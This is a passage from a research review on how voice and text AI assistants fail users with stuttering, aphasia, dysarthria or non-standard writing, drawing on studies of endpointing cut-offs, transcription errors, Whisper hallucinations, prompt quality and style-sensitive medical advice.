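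She faces 125 spoken checks rather than 100 because the agent also mishears a fifth of her corrections (100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125). Checking halves her burden but leaves it ten times as high as other customers'. The real figure would probably be worse, since a recogniser that mishears a word once is likely to mishear it again for the same reason, as happened to the person who repeated a tracking number about ten times. An agent that only asks more often therefore puts the most work on the people it understands least.

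In this example, a tap on the screen brings her costs level with everyone else's, but dysarthria often comes with conditions that also affect the hands, and a tap may then cost far more than 10p. The bank can also reduce the other two terms, the chance of error and the cost of a mistake. If the sound alone favours "fifteen" by four to one, and her past payments make £15 twenty times likelier than £50, the combined odds are 80 to 1. The chance of error falls to about 1.2% and the expected loss to 12p, so the agent need not ask. It should still display the amount before sending it, because it will probably be wrong when she does mean £50. If the bank held each payment for ten minutes with a cancel button, a mistake might cost her only £1. Even at the original odds of four to one, the expected loss would then be 20p, and the agent should not ask.

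Banks have a reason to get this calculation wrong. A bank that refunds wrong payments but does not pay for its customers' time would spend the least by checking everything. It would also ask her too often if it assumed that asking her costs 20p, the figure for the average customer.

### When the typical answer is wrong for the user

These examples assume that the problem lies in what the system receives, but it can also lie in how the user understands the reply. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that better training can reduce the second problem but not remove it.

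They call an output "model-typical" if it is representative of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations. For example, a model asked which Louis was the last king of France before the First Republic might assign "XVI" a probability of 99%. A user's interpretation of an output is typical if most of the population would share it. Nearly everyone reads "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but someone prone to paranoia may read it as a threat, or as a hint that they should kill themselves. Most users interpret a typical output in the typical way, so no problem arises. But the same output can be inappropriate for users who interpret language differently, even though nothing is wrong with it by ordinary standards.

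Their main example is a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would suit most people who might send that message, but it supports this patient's delusion.

Garcia and colleagues argue that teaching the model to detect false claims would not solve the problem. A chatbot cannot tell from one message whether a cartel is really involved. Even if it could, it would still have to decide how to respond, as a psychiatrist who knows that a belief is false must decide whether to acknowledge the patient's feelings, test the belief against reality or steer the conversation elsewhere. Questions and requests can also do harm, although they are neither true nor false. Garcia and colleagues cite a Florida boy who died by suicide after a chatbot playing a fictional character urged him to "come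 home" to her, and a Belgian man who killed himself after long conversations with another chatbot.

They see limits in several technical remedies. Patients in distress are unlikely to write skilful prompts. Fine-tuning on data from a particular group helps its typical members, but not someone whose circumstances are unusual even for that group. They imagine a patient with paranoid anxiety who is snowed in and fears running out of medication, while the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. A model with good general training on anxiety might suggest calling the partner, which would only remind the patient how alone they are. They concede that clarifying questions can help a great deal, but a person in crisis may be unable to answer them. Constant tracking of location and biometric signals would supply the missing context but severely invade privacy, and could itself worsen paranoia.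 They therefore propose introducing psychiatric chatbots in supervised stages, starting with low-risk patients, and withdrawing approval for any use where evidence of harm appears.

The argument rests on imagined patients and two reported deaths, not on experiments. It shows that such mismatches are possible, but not how often they happen. Human clinicians cannot eliminate them either. The argument also applies better to some users than to others. Many people with aphasia understand a plain sentence as anyone else would but have difficulty producing one. The argument applies better to an autistic user who reads literally and takes "you might want to check the dose" as a remark about what they might want.

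This case does challenge the rule against inferring bad intent or low ability from an unusual message, because taking the cartel message at face value is the mistake here. But that rule is about how a message is written, and the warning sign here is what the patient reports, which would be just as worrying in perfect prose. The assistant doesn't have to guess a diagnosis either, because the same reply would suit someone with a delusion and someone whom criminals were actually chasing. It could say that this sounds frightening, ask what has happened today, and add that anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

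### Developers' published behaviour documents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists five things a helpful answer should take into account: what the person is asking for, the goal behind it, standards the person would not think to mention, the person's autonomy, and their wellbeing. None of the five mentions disability or atypical communication, but together they address many of the same concerns. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", care about wellbeing without being paternalistic, and treat people as intelligent adults.

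The model should also look for the "most plausible interpretation" of what a person wants. This helps the man asking about his tablets only if the model considers what someone who writes as he does would plausibly mean. If it relies on what most people would mean by the same words, the result is the mismatch that Garcia and colleagues describe.

Askell and colleagues also write that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw and training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help on emotional topics might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a model that learned to simplify every answer to a misspelt message might learn to talk down to people. This favours teaching the five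 candidate rules as defaults, together with the reasons for them. It doesn't apply to pause limits, which are ordinary software settings that the model's judgement cannot change.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave, has included defaults relevant to accommodation since the first version. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "assume best intentions" and "ask clarifying questions when necessary". In a later version, OpenAI (2025) conceded that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". It also illustrated why an agent should ask with an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes all the files.

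The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, including care, which means attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants. As Newsroom America summarises them, these principles are general and none singles out disabled users. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, says that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. OpenAI cautions that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

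Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The question about the tablets would make a harder example, because the model has to balance brevity and safety while interpreting an ambiguous "two".

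Microsoft's revised standard is aimed at the companies and teams responsible for a system. The changes Microsoft describes cover who is responsible for what and which uses need additional safeguards. They do not cover how a model should talk to someone who communicates atypically. However, the standard sets separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. A requirement to offer adjustable pauses would fit at the platform level, and a requirement to offer a human alternative would fit at the application level.

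### Objections in principle

Some disability scholars think accommodation is the wrong goal. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw on crip theory, a school of disability studies named after a reclaimed slur that questions the idea of a normal body or mind. They argue that treating accessibility as protection and accommodation casts disabled people as passive recipients, while others decide what the technology is for. Accommodation also creates work for disabled users, who often have to supply recordings or images and help tune a system to personalise it. Relying too much on this kind of personalisation can shift responsibility onto them and distract from more basic changes.

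Much of this criticism is right, and a duty that applied only after a request would do little to address it. The anticipatory duty partly addresses it, because a company has to review its defaults before anyone complains. Treating repeated failure as a trigger also spares some users from having to explain themselves. Developers could also treat requests as evidence about the default. If thousands of users ask for shorter answers, the standard answer is probably too long. None of these measures gives disabled people a say in what developers build, which is what Tang and colleagues mainly want.

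A system that works equally well on average for disabled and non-disabled people may still need to make accommodations. Suppose a speech recogniser has a word error rate of 10% for typical speakers. If nine people with dysarthria have a rate of 5% and a tenth has 55%, their average is also 10%, but the tenth person cannot use the recogniser. Equal accuracy also doesn't help someone who cannot get through six paragraphs of text. Disability law expects some people to get more favourable treatment for these reasons.

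Universal design, or building one product to suit as many people as possible, is a stronger alternative. Longer pauses and plainer answers would help many people who would never ask for them. But people's needs can conflict. Guo and colleagues note that people with cognitive disabilities may require slower synthetic speech, while people with visual impairments may find the usual rates too slow. Tang and colleagues say that in video meetings, blind participants may want visual privacy while deaf participants want visual cues. No single setting can satisfy both groups, so even a well-designed product needs options and a person or system to offer them.

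For most changes of form, following users' ordinary preferences will produce the same behaviour as a duty to accommodate. An assistant that remembers "keep it short" will accommodate many disabled users without anyone mentioning disability, and OpenAI has taken this approach to style. The two approaches differ when something competes with the user's wish. A shop whose assistant always sends the full returns policy can reasonably override a customer who simply likes brevity, but it needs a much better reason if the customer cannot follow the long version. Relying on preferences also favours people who can describe what they want and find the settings page, which some people with aphasia or an intellectual disability cannot do. And as Garcia and colleagues observe, a patient may welcome a reply that reinforces a delusion, so a preference is not always a good guide to what helps.

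Another worry is that adapting to how people write is a form of profiling. If short, broken messages get simple answers, a professor with aphasia may get a child's version of her own subject, and a migrant writing in a second language may be treated the same way. This is a real danger, especially when the system adapts silently. An assistant can avoid most of it by responding to trouble in the current conversation instead of classifying the person, and by making the change visible, for example by asking "Would you like a shorter version?" It should store the preference ("prefers short replies") only if the user agrees, and should not store a theory about the cause. The assistant will still make some inferences, since deciding that a message is unclear is a judgement about its writer. But an assistant that never adapted would also be making an assumption, that all its users are typical.

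The legal duty falls on the company and not the model, and the candidate rules do not depend on changing that. They resemble the instructions a company gives its call-centre staff about letting callers finish. The company writes them because staff or software will be handling the conversation when the need arises. If the model breaks the rule and hangs up, the caller's complaint is still against the company, which cannot excuse itself by showing that it told the model to wait.

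## Experiments with atypical speech

In most voice assistants, several programs process a person's speech before it reaches the language model, and atypical speech can cause any of them to fail.

### From the microphone to the answer

A request usually starts with a button press or a wake word such as "Alexa". The device may then filter out background noise, and a voice activity detector separates speech from silence. The speech recogniser transcribes the request based on how the words sound and which words usually occur together, while the endpointer checks whether the request has ended. The text goes to a language model, or in older assistants to a simpler program that matches it to a command. Some newer voice models process sound directly, without transcribing it, but their developers still have to decide when the model should start talking.

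Suppose someone who stammers wants to say, "Turn off all the alarms except the six o'clock one." They block for two seconds after "alarms" and then say "ex-ex-except". If the endpointer treats the block as the end of the request, the transcript is "turn off all the alarms". Half of the ten words are missing, a WER of 50%, but the rest are correct and make a sensible command. Nothing in the transcript indicates an error, so a language model turns off the six o'clock alarm too.

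If the endpointer waits, the recogniser may write "turn off all the alarms eggs eggs except the six o'clock one". The two extra words give a WER of 20%. A language model can probably still work out what the speaker meant, even though this transcript looks sillier than the first.

Earlier stages of audio processing can also remove information that later ones need. In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) passed 8,000 short podcast clips through a simulated chain of noise removal, volume adjustment, compression and voice activity detection, then ran a program that detects stuttering. Its F1 score (a measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.638 to 0.465 for blocks, but by only about 0.02 for fillers such as "um". Blocks are often silent, and the voice activity detector alone deleted 78% of the silence.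 Adjusting the program's decision threshold restored most of the F1 score, but it remained worse at telling clips with blocks from clips without them. The study tested stuttering detection, not transcription. The result matters for an assistant designed to wait longer after detecting a block, because the silence may be removed before the assistant can measure it.

### Being cut off

The most detailed study of voice assistants and people who stutter dates from 2023. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people in the US who stutter and tested recordings from 91, with 53 people taking part in both. Of those surveyed, 41 said that strangers usually or always understood them, but 32 of the 59 who had used voice assistants said that the assistants understood them only sometimes or less often.

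Being cut off was the most common reason for not using assistants more, given by 36 of those 59. Most people who had been cut off blamed a pause or a block. One participant said that the pressure to rush "makes my speech worse", so one cut-off can make the next more likely. Of the 61, 25 said that wake words worked only sometimes, rarely or never. All 27 people whose devices let them hold down a button while talking found this useful, because the device listens until they let go. Better software would not help everyone, because some participants did not want other people to hear them talking to a device, and 13 of the 59 said that speaking took too much physical effort.

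Lea and colleagues then measured the cut-offs. Apple's endpointer continuously estimated how likely it was that the speaker had finished, and stopped listening when the estimate passed a threshold. Engineers had set the threshold so that 3% of requests from the general population would end too early. For 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, the figure was 23.8%, and seven of them lost more than half of their requests. The researchers used recordings from the other 50 participants to choose higher thresholds, which they tested on the same 41 people:

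| Threshold chosen for | Requests cut off | Median delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The threshold for a mild stutter reduced cut-offs by 79.1%, the study's best-known result. This took changing only one number, without any improvement in word recognition. However, users wait over a second longer for each reply, which people who rarely block may find annoying. Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose from a few settings.

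Newer voice models face the same trade-off. Full-duplex models listen while they talk, so people can interrupt them. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes one called Diffuplex. With Fisher, a collection of fast-paced conversations, in its training data, Diffuplex replied sooner but handled pauses worse. Without Fisher, it relied more on whether the words so far made a complete request. Two other models trained on similar conversations, Moshi and PersonaPlex, also tended to mistake a pause for the end of a turn. Relying on meaning would help a speaker who blocks after "except" in "turn off all the alarms except", which is plainly unfinished. It would not help much if the speaker blocked just before "except", because "turn off all the alarms" is already a complete request.

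Developers can train models to handle pauses, but they have to do it deliberately. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that openly available full-duplex models performed very badly on pauses unless they had been trained specifically for turn-taking.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) compares commercial and open voice models on disfluent speech. Ultravox interrupted users in 47.9% of turns, Grok in 25.5% and GPT-Realtime in 13.5%. GPT-Realtime replied as often as Ultravox, so its lower rate was not the result of staying silent. Grok usually waited to speak, but in 41.6% of cases it began using a tool, such as a search or a booking system, before the user had finished. Starting a search early does no harm, but if the tool controls alarms, someone who blocks before "except" in "cancel all my alarms except the six o'clock one" could lose that alarm without ever being interrupted.

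These figures are a poor guide to how often the same models interrupt people who stutter. Nearly everyone says "um" and restarts sentences, but few people get stuck in the middle of a word for several seconds. Apple's older endpointer cut off people with moderate or severe stutters about eight times as often as the general population. A live test with people who stutter would show whether newer models have narrowed that gap. It should count actions taken too early as well as interruptions. Pattanayak and colleagues cite *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) for the point that advice on deploying such systems lags behind the work on building them.

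### Getting the words wrong

Lea and colleagues tested Apple's recogniser separately from its endpointer. Its average word error rate was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, about the same as for the general population, but 13.6% for those with a moderate stutter and 49.2% for those with a severe one. Accuracy therefore depended much more on severity than on whether someone stuttered at all, and the overall average of 19.8% is a poor guide to the error rate most speakers would see.

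In the group of 41, about four-fifths of the errors were extra words. People who often repeated parts of words had much higher error rates, whereas frequent blocks had no clear effect on errors. Blocks had the largest effect on cut-offs. People who mainly block therefore need more time to speak, while people who mainly repeat syllables need a more accurate recogniser.

The researchers made two changes to recognition. First, they gave more weight to which words usually occur together and penalised extra words, which lowered the average WER for the 41 speakers from 25.4% to 12.4%. They then deleted repeated words that rarely appear side by side in ordinary text, along with stray instances of "oh", which lowered it further to 9.9%. Neither change affected endpointing, so this improvement is separate from the 79.1% reduction in cut-offs. The first change may make rare words harder to recognise,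 and the second could turn "I am so so happy" into "I am so happy".

General progress in speech recognition had helped too, but more slowly. When Lea and colleagues ran all 91 people's recordings through Apple's archived recognisers, the error rate fell from 29.5% with the 2017 version to 19.9% with the 2022 version.

Repetitions also caused the most trouble in tests of other recognisers. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) tested OpenAI's widely used Whisper on podcasts featuring people who stutter. Whisper did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, especially when sounds were repeated. In *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small version of Whisper had a WER of 21.5% on recordings of English speakers who stutter, and two other open recognisers had 27.1% and 35.9%. A fourth, tested on stuttered Mandarin, had 41.9%. Xu and colleagues chose these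 models partly for their efficiency, so the best current recognisers may do better. Scores also depend on whether the reference transcript keeps the repetitions, so *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) uses two references.

Artificial speech produced a much higher figure. In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language*, Muhammad, Djuliansah and colleagues (2026) inserted repetitions, stretched sounds and fillers into written sentences and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. A version of Whisper had a WER of 81.8% on this speech and 10.0% on fluent synthetic speech. It is hard to know how well this result applies to real speakers, because a synthesiser may stutter in ways no person does. The method also left out blocks, the type of stuttering most closely linked to cut-offs. Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) used a safer design, testing six recognisers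 on both real and synthetic stuttering.

The Indonesian study shows why a fix developed for English may fail in other languages. In Indonesian, doubling a word can make it plural, so "sapi" is a cow and "sapi-sapi" means cows. Software that removes repeated words to help people who stutter could change the meaning of what fluent speakers say.

More disfluency does not always mean more errors. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, analysed five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men, using a variant of Whisper designed to transcribe every "um". The man with the most disfluencies (111) had an average number of errors, because most of his were fillers and the recogniser transcribed 93% of all fillers correctly. It correctly transcribed only 30% to 56% of interrupted or repeated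 words and part-words. The man with the second-highest count produced mostly these, and his WER was 32.4%. Another man produced about as many but was not among the three worst-transcribed speakers, and unclear articulation seems to explain the difference.

The study did not select the men for stuttering, and its reference transcripts were corrected versions of the recogniser's own output, which may have hidden some errors. But a larger test, *What the Filler?* (Wepner, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), supports its point about fillers. Nine recognisers and 54 human listeners all had more difficulty with other disfluencies than with fillers. Knowing only that a user is disfluent is therefore little help in predicting whether a recogniser will transcribe their speech accurately.

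Aphasia varies at least as much. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial recognisers on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. The average WER was about 7% for people without aphasia, 11.7% for those with anomic aphasia, who mainly have trouble finding words, and 21.5% for those with Broca's aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases. It was 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe type, but only 12 speakers had this type. The best product also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so a company that chose a recogniser by its average score could choose the wrong one for people with severe aphasia.

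Mei and colleagues published these results in June 2026 but had collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the results do not show how current products perform. They also had to avoid Microsoft's default setting, which stopped transcribing during long pauses, so their scores leave out a failure that a customer using the default would have met. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a more recent benchmark of four recognisers, in which the best one had a median WER of about 21%. All four produced too few verbs, and the verb in a request often determines whether an assistant books something or cancels it.

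### Sentences that nobody said

A recogniser can also add whole sentences. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people with and without aphasia. One speaker said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper transcribed most of this correctly, then added an instruction about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

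The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing each recording twice and checking by hand any long passages that differed. They found it in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method misses any invented text that was identical both times. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, made-up health problems or links to websites.

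The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. That difference is statistically significant but small, and long pauses seem to account for part of it. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. When Koenecke and colleagues controlled for pauses, the number of words and the speaker's background, the remaining effect of aphasia was not statistically significant. Other people who pause for a long time, including people who block, may therefore face the same risk.

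In December 2023, the researchers reran the 187 recordings through Whisper and found invented text in only 12, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the inventions were partly random and the researchers had picked recordings where Whisper had already failed. They also reran 250 recordings chosen at random and found one new case of invented text. At the old rate, they would have expected three or four. This suggests that Whisper had improved, although the numbers are very small.

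The comparison with other companies' products has the same problem. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no invented text on the 187 recordings, but those were the recordings on which Whisper had failed, and other recognisers might fail on different ones.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the same aphasia recordings, though it got stuck repeating words on ten of them. Other researchers have tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where any text is an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a newer version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. On a different set, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured rates of 86.9% for large-v3 and 72.6% for a smaller version (*Whisper Hallucination Detection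 and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). They reduced these rates to 27.3% and 14.1% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with little loss of accuracy on real speech.

These percentages come from recordings with no speech, which differ from sentences with long pauses, so they are weak evidence of how often Whisper would invent a sentence when transcribing a person with aphasia. They do show that Whisper still tended to fill silence with text after the improvements of 2023. Average WER would barely reflect this tendency, because an invention in one transcript out of a hundred hardly changes the average. Yet a single invention could add a false illness to a person's medical record.

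### Whether the final answer gets worse

Lea and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that bad transcripts cause assistants to choose the wrong action. They fed the transcripts into the part of the assistant that works out which action a user wants. It chose wrongly for 4.9% of requests from people with a mild stutter, 7.3% from people with a moderate stutter and 18.4% from people with a severe stutter. These rates are much lower than the WERs for moderate and severe stutters, because an assistant can often recognise a command despite a few wrong words. For the 41 test speakers, the two changes to recognition cut the rate of wrong actions from 10.4% to 5.4%.

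Most of the benefit for these speakers seems to come from waiting longer before treating a request as finished, which is also the simpler change. If every cut-off ruined a request, and cut-offs and wrong actions occurred independently, Apple's original system would have failed on about 32% of these speakers' requests. Better recognition alone would have lowered that to 28%, the endpointing threshold for a mild stutter alone to 15%, and both together to 10%. These figures are rough, since some cut-off requests still work and the same request may have both problems.

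All of this was an offline test of an assistant that chose from a set of commands. Participants made up their own requests in response to prompts, which is more natural than reading sentences aloud, but they recorded them alone in a quiet room. Someone who stammers more on a busy street, or after being misunderstood, would probably get worse results.

A modern language model may recover more from a garbled transcript. Xu and colleagues had several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correct transcripts of stuttered speech and check one another's work. The average WER of their four recognisers fell from 31.6% to 18.7%, and the text came closer to what the speakers had meant. Processing a short exchange took about three seconds, including reading the corrected text aloud in a copy of the speaker's voice. But a language model can only correct errors that leave some trace. It may correct "eggs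 eggs except" to "except", but "turn off all the alarms" shows no sign of an error, and an invented sentence may look like something the user really said.

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing current models' answers. It is a set of 1,000 mostly multiple-choice questions about recordings in Spanish. Of these, 158 involve people whose speech was affected by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. In one recording, a 28-year-old woman gives the date of her ALS diagnosis and the life expectancy patients usually hear. The model has to say whether she has already lived longer than that.

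| System | Correct, impaired speech | Correct, typical speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human listener | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7% | 72.5% |
| Whisper transcript, answered by Qwen3-4B | 63.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with no audio | 46.2% | 41.2% |

Gemini and Gemma did far worse on impaired speech, and with this many questions the differences are too large to be chance. The performance of the other audio models that López and colleagues tested dropped much less or not at all, so a company could avoid much of the problem by testing models on impaired speech before choosing one.

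However, the two sets of questions differed in difficulty. Qwen3-4B did better on the impaired-speech questions even when it had no recording, so those questions may have been easier to guess. A model could therefore understand impaired speech less well and still get the same score. Gemini's result is also less certain than the others, because its test left out the longest recordings due to a technical limit.

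ESCUCHA tests whether a model can answer questions about someone else's recorded speech. In its spoken-question section, a synthetic voice asks the questions. None of the speakers with ALS or a stroke asked an assistant for anything, so the results do not show whether they would get worse answers than other users.

A direct test of whether transcription errors make a language model's answers worse would be simple to design. People with dysarthria, aphasia or a stammer would ask an assistant their own questions aloud, then confirm what they had meant, in writing or with a helper. Researchers would give the same language model both the assistant's transcript and the confirmed wording, and count how often the answers differed in a way that mattered to the person. Until someone runs it, the evidence that these errors make answers worse comes from an older assistant that chose among commands and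 from two audio models that did badly in Spanish.

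## Experiments with atypical writing

A typed message reaches the language model without passing through a speech recogniser, so if the answer gets worse, the cause is how the model handles the text. Researchers usually test this by wording a request in several ways and comparing the answers. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, putting patients' messages entirely in lower case changed the medical advice. In another, a scoring system gave students nearly the same average mark after researchers garbled most of the students' words.

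### Spelling, organisation and tone

A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Headache" may be a single token, while "hedake" is split into several pieces that seldom occur together. The model can usually still infer the word from its context. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted the English words that would become indistinguishable if the order of their inner letters did not matter, such as "form" and "from". These made up only about 0.12% of the distinct words in a large British collection of texts. BERT, an older model, picked the right word from the rest of the sentence 96.6% of the time, but none of the surrounding words were scrambled. When many words are wrong at once, each is less useful for identifying the others. Missing words can cause more difficulty than misspelt ones, as in "two now?", the question from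 the man who had forgotten his tablet.

How a prompt is organised affects which facts the model uses. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without a lawyer often bury the decisive fact in a long story or leave it out. They cite research showing that models use information best when it comes at the start or end of a long prompt, and a test in which models silently made up a missing detail 41.1% of the time. A prompt in plain words also makes a reply in plain words more likely, because a model learns to produce text that fits what came before.

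Tone can change how serious a problem seems. "My chest hurts" and "I think maybe my chest kind of hurts" may describe the same symptom, but people probably hedge more about minor complaints, and a model could learn that pattern from their writing. It might then give milder advice to someone who hedges about everything. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on tone measure only how advice changes, not why.

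### How weaker prompts affected answers

The most detailed study of these features is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026). The researchers built FABLE, a set of 190,911 English prompts for writing tasks such as drafting an email, editing a text or writing a story. They started from about 174,000 prompts that people had typed to chatbots in English or Chinese. A language model then translated Chinese prompts into English several times, at different levels of skill.

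The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five dimensions, taken from a standard scheme for marking second-language writing. Content means how relevant and developed the ideas are, organisation means their order and coherence, and vocabulary means the range and choice of words. Language use covers grammar and sentence construction, and mechanics covers spelling, punctuation and capital letters. One prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level and "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" at the highest. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning.

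Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models received no information about the writer beyond the prompt, whereas some other experiments supply a short biography of the user.

The models did not copy surface errors, so a badly spelt request still got a well-spelt reply. But replies mirrored the prompt's content, organisation and vocabulary, so a muddled request for an email tended to produce a less organised email. This second finding is less certain than the first because it comes from three smaller models outside the group of 34.

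Another language model then scored the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5. It saw a fluent translation of the request, so it judged the reply against what the user had meant. Zhou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each dimension contributed when the others stayed the same:

Q = a + b₁C + b₂V + b₃L + b₄M + other factors

Here Q is the quality of the reply, a is a constant, and C, V, L and M are the prompt's levels for content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. The other factors are the model's size and family and the lengths of the prompt and the reply. The researchers left out organisation because it was too closely correlated with the other dimensions for the regression to separate its effect. A one-level increase in any of the four included dimensions was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in quality. Content and mechanics had the larger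 effects.

These numbers look tiny, but they add up for someone who is weak in several respects. If the smallest of the four coefficients is 0.04 and the largest 0.14, their sum must lie between 0.26 and 0.46. The estimated losses are then:

| Prompt, compared with one at level 4 throughout | Loss of quality on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Level 1 for mechanics, level 4 for the other three | Up to 0.42 |
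| Level 3 for all four | 0.26 to 0.46 |
| Level 1 for all four | 0.78 to 1.38 |

On this scale 4 means "good" and 3 means "average", so the weakest writer might get an average answer where the strongest gets a good one. Someone with dyslexia who has plenty to say but spells badly would see a much smaller drop in quality. The estimates assume that every step between levels has the same effect, and few people are at either extreme on all four dimensions.

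Zhou and colleagues compare the effect with that of model size, where a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of only 0.21 points. The effect of weak writing looks very large by comparison, but this is also because size mattered little in this test.

The main regression is also limited because it does not hold the original request constant. A detailed request may get a better answer because it gives the model more information, however good the writer's English. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, using the same three smaller models. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with worse answers, which is hard to explain and suggests that the separate coefficients are not very reliable. The pattern also varied by task. In fiction, for example, richer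 vocabulary in the prompt went with worse answers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap than weak vocabulary and organisation. That fits their finding about mirroring better than their finding about quality, in which mechanics had one of the two largest effects. A user's spelling mistakes may make the reply less useful even if the reply doesn't repeat them.

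The quality scores are only moderately reliable. On 100 replies, the judging model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's scores, which suggests that they accounted for about 30% of the variation in how people rated the replies. Random errors by the judge would make the estimates less precise but wouldn't bias them. A consistent preference for sophisticated prose would be worse, because the judge would then mark down plain replies to plain prompts. That penalty might be fair for a job application, but a user who wants a tenancy agreement explained might need a plain reply.

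### Medical advice that changes with style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes changes the medical advice a model gives, since such changes can be dangerous. They took 61 cancer cases with patients' questions, all written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each message in nine ways while trying to keep the medical facts the same. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered both the original and altered messages. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get something further, such as a test.

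A model can change its advice even when the message stays the same. The researchers therefore ran the original messages more than once and subtracted that background rate. The table gives the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed towards staying at home | Wrongly changed towards staying at home |
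|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had clinicians' answers, so it can be higher than the one before it.

Typing errors made the advice less stable and made models 1.9 points less likely to recommend seeing a clinician, but did not clearly shift the advice towards staying at home. Colourful language, such as "wow" and "really", had the largest effect. The result for lower case is the most surprising, since many people type that way and it makes no word harder to understand.

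The LLMs' advice changed, in either direction, 7 to 9 percent of the time. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* incorrectly describes this range as an increase in suggestions that patients manage at home. Across all nine alterations, the average shift towards staying at home was about 4.6 points, and the average wrong shift was about 4.1. These figures are still worrying for a service that answers thousands of patients.

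Tone may be medically relevant. A patient who says a pain is "possibly" there gives a doctor less information than one who says it is there, and the doctor might reasonably respond differently. The researchers produced the uncertain versions by asking the smaller Llama model, which also classified the replies, to add words such as "maybe" and "sort of". This may have changed what some patients seemed to be reporting. Lower case and extra spaces don't raise this problem, because ordinary software made those changes without altering the words.

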